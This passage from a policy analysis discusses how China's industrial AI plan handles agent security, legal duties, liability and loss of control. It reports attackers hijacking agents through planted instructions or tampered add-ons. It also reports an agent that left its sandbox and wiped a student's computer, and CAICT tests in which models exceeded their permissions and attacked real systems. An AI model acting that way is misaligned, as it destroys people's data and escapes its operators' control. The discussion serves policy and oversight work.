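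Risk warnings have been the most visible part of the work. In March, MIIT's national vulnerability database issued "six dos and six don'ts" for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). Under this guidance, users should install official updates, limit the agent's exposure to the internet and give it only the permissions it needs. Its examples covered offices, IT operations, personal assistants and financial trading. A separate warning for industrial users described how attackers could take over an agent through planted instructions or tampered add-ons and then reach control systems.

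In July, the same database published a warning about certain versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Yicai's *工信部发布防范AI编程工具Claude Code安全后门隐患的风险提示* (2026) reproduces the notice, which alleges that the tool sent users' location and identity data to a remote server without consent. The notice uses the word "backdoor" for this data collection, although it does not describe a way to take control of a computer. It also advises restricting what programming tools can send out of core networks, which is sensible for any tool, Chinese or foreign.

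None of these warnings describes a factory accident. The closest case comes from a university. Xu Ke, a Tsinghua professor, told a computing conference in October that a student had asked an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox, a closed-off test environment. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and wiped all the data. The lack of published factory cases is only weak evidence that factories are safe, because companies have little reason to publicise a near miss. In October, Hu was still calling for better incident-reporting systems, which suggests this part of measure 19 was unfinished.

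### What firms must do and what they may do

Appendix 2 mixes legal duties with advice. The laws that firms are to "implement" bind them with or without the plan, but firms can decline to do what the appendix "encourages".

| Action | Basis | Status for a factory |
|---|---|---|
| Grade data and protect the sensitive grades | Data Security Law and MIIT's 2022 trial measures | Binding |
| Protect networks and keep logs | Cybersecurity Law | Binding |
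| Grade its own industrial internet security and fix problems | MIIT's 2024 management measures | Required by the regulator |
| Understand the safety of new technology and train staff to use it | Work Safety Law | Binding |
| Test models for hallucination and robustness | Appendix 2, article 25 | Encouraged |
| Filter inputs and outputs; check AI suppliers | Appendix 2, article 25 | Advice |

The data rules are the most detailed. A firm that handles "important" data must assess its risks every year, and serious failures can bring fines of up to 2 million yuan, or 10 million for violations involving "core" data. Enforcement will still take time. MIIT's *工业领域数据安全能力提升实施方案（2024-2026年）* (2024), its programme for applying these rules in industry, aims for more than 45,000 firms, about 9% of above-scale industrial firms, to be grading and protecting their data by the end of 2026.

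China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. ETO's *OpenClaw takes China by storm* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology documents, describes the law as setting out network users' responsibilities. The amendment added an article on AI that covers what the state should do, such as improving ethics rules and monitoring risks, and gives factories no new duties.

The Work Safety Law may matter more on the factory floor than the plan's security articles, which don't cite it. It has long required firms that adopt new technology to understand its safety characteristics and take protective measures. That could cover a model that controls a furnace, but the law doesn't specify how much testing is enough, and nobody fully understands how a large model reaches its answers. Firms must report accidents under the same body of law. If a model sends a dangerous setting and an operator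 catches it in time, the firm may not have to report it, although other plants with the same model would benefit from knowing.

Several experts have asked who pays when an agent causes damage. Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, told the October conference that an agent can't bear legal responsibility, so the responsibility falls on the people, organisations and platforms behind it. If an agent breaks the bracket maker's die, that could include the bracket maker, the supplier that installed the agent and the developer of the model. Appendix 2 gives firms the "main responsibility" for their use of AI, so the bracket maker should agree in its contracts who is liable for what before it switches the agent on.

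In November, CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and 16 other organisations also launched a self-discipline convention on agents, Science and Technology Daily reported. It covers how agents establish trust and connect to one another. Measure 18 calls for this kind of self-discipline, but a factory can't rely on it as it could on a law.

### Models that escape control

Neither the plan's main text nor its appendices address people losing control of advanced models. The closest provisions are a graded management system for agents and the standards on emergency response. The plan doesn't require developers to test whether a model stays within its authority or whether operators can always shut it down. Appendix 1 calls for software with stronger "self-evolution" capabilities without saying who should approve the changes. A speaker at the October conference proposed allowing AI to improve itself but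 not to approve its own evolution.

Version 2.0 of the national safety framework, from September 2025, already included preventing loss of control among its principles, so the plan's omission of the subject can't have been due to ignorance. The plan probably leaves it to general AI policy because it deals with steelworks and textile mills.

Evidence of the risks grew during 2026. Hu writes that CAICT reproduced tests in which some leading models, under particular conditions, exceeded their permissions and attacked real systems. She cautions that the results don't show AI is generally out of control, and that some tests were run with the protections in public products switched off. But she expects the risk to spread as AI enters industrial software and energy systems, and to threaten people's physical safety once agents control robots.

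National policy then went beyond the plan's scope. On 3 November, the NDRC announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Although the essay has no legal force, it makes it easier for officials to propose strict regulations.

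Someone could take that warning seriously and still think that rules for each industry are enough for factories. Engineers have decades of experience with machines that fail, and they can build a device that blocks a dangerous temperature setting without knowing why a model produced it. Steelmakers also know which temperatures are dangerous, which the people drafting a general AI law wouldn't. On this view, a national law would mostly add paperwork for plants that use AI only to check for scratches.

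Zhou Bowen writes that the current rules don't fully cover the particular risks of AI in industry. CAICT's January report on AI safety governance gives some reasons: AI is harder to test than ordinary networks, the defences are still experimental, and existing management methods fit it poorly. Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of MIIT, warned in July that an agent's ability to act by itself could turn one weakness into a chain reaction across industries. The plan's goals could make this more likely. If 50 steelworks all build on the shared industry model that MIIT wants, a bad update could affect all of them on the same day, rather than only one as it would if each had its own model.

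Industry rules look sufficient for a model that can only suggest settings to a controller with fixed limits. They are much weaker for an agent that can also read email, place orders and log in to other systems, because a machine's safety devices can't stop the agent from doing harm elsewhere. A steelworks can't properly test the agent's underlying model, since that takes specialists, a lot of computing power and access that only the developer has. A national law could require developers to do that testing and give factories the results.
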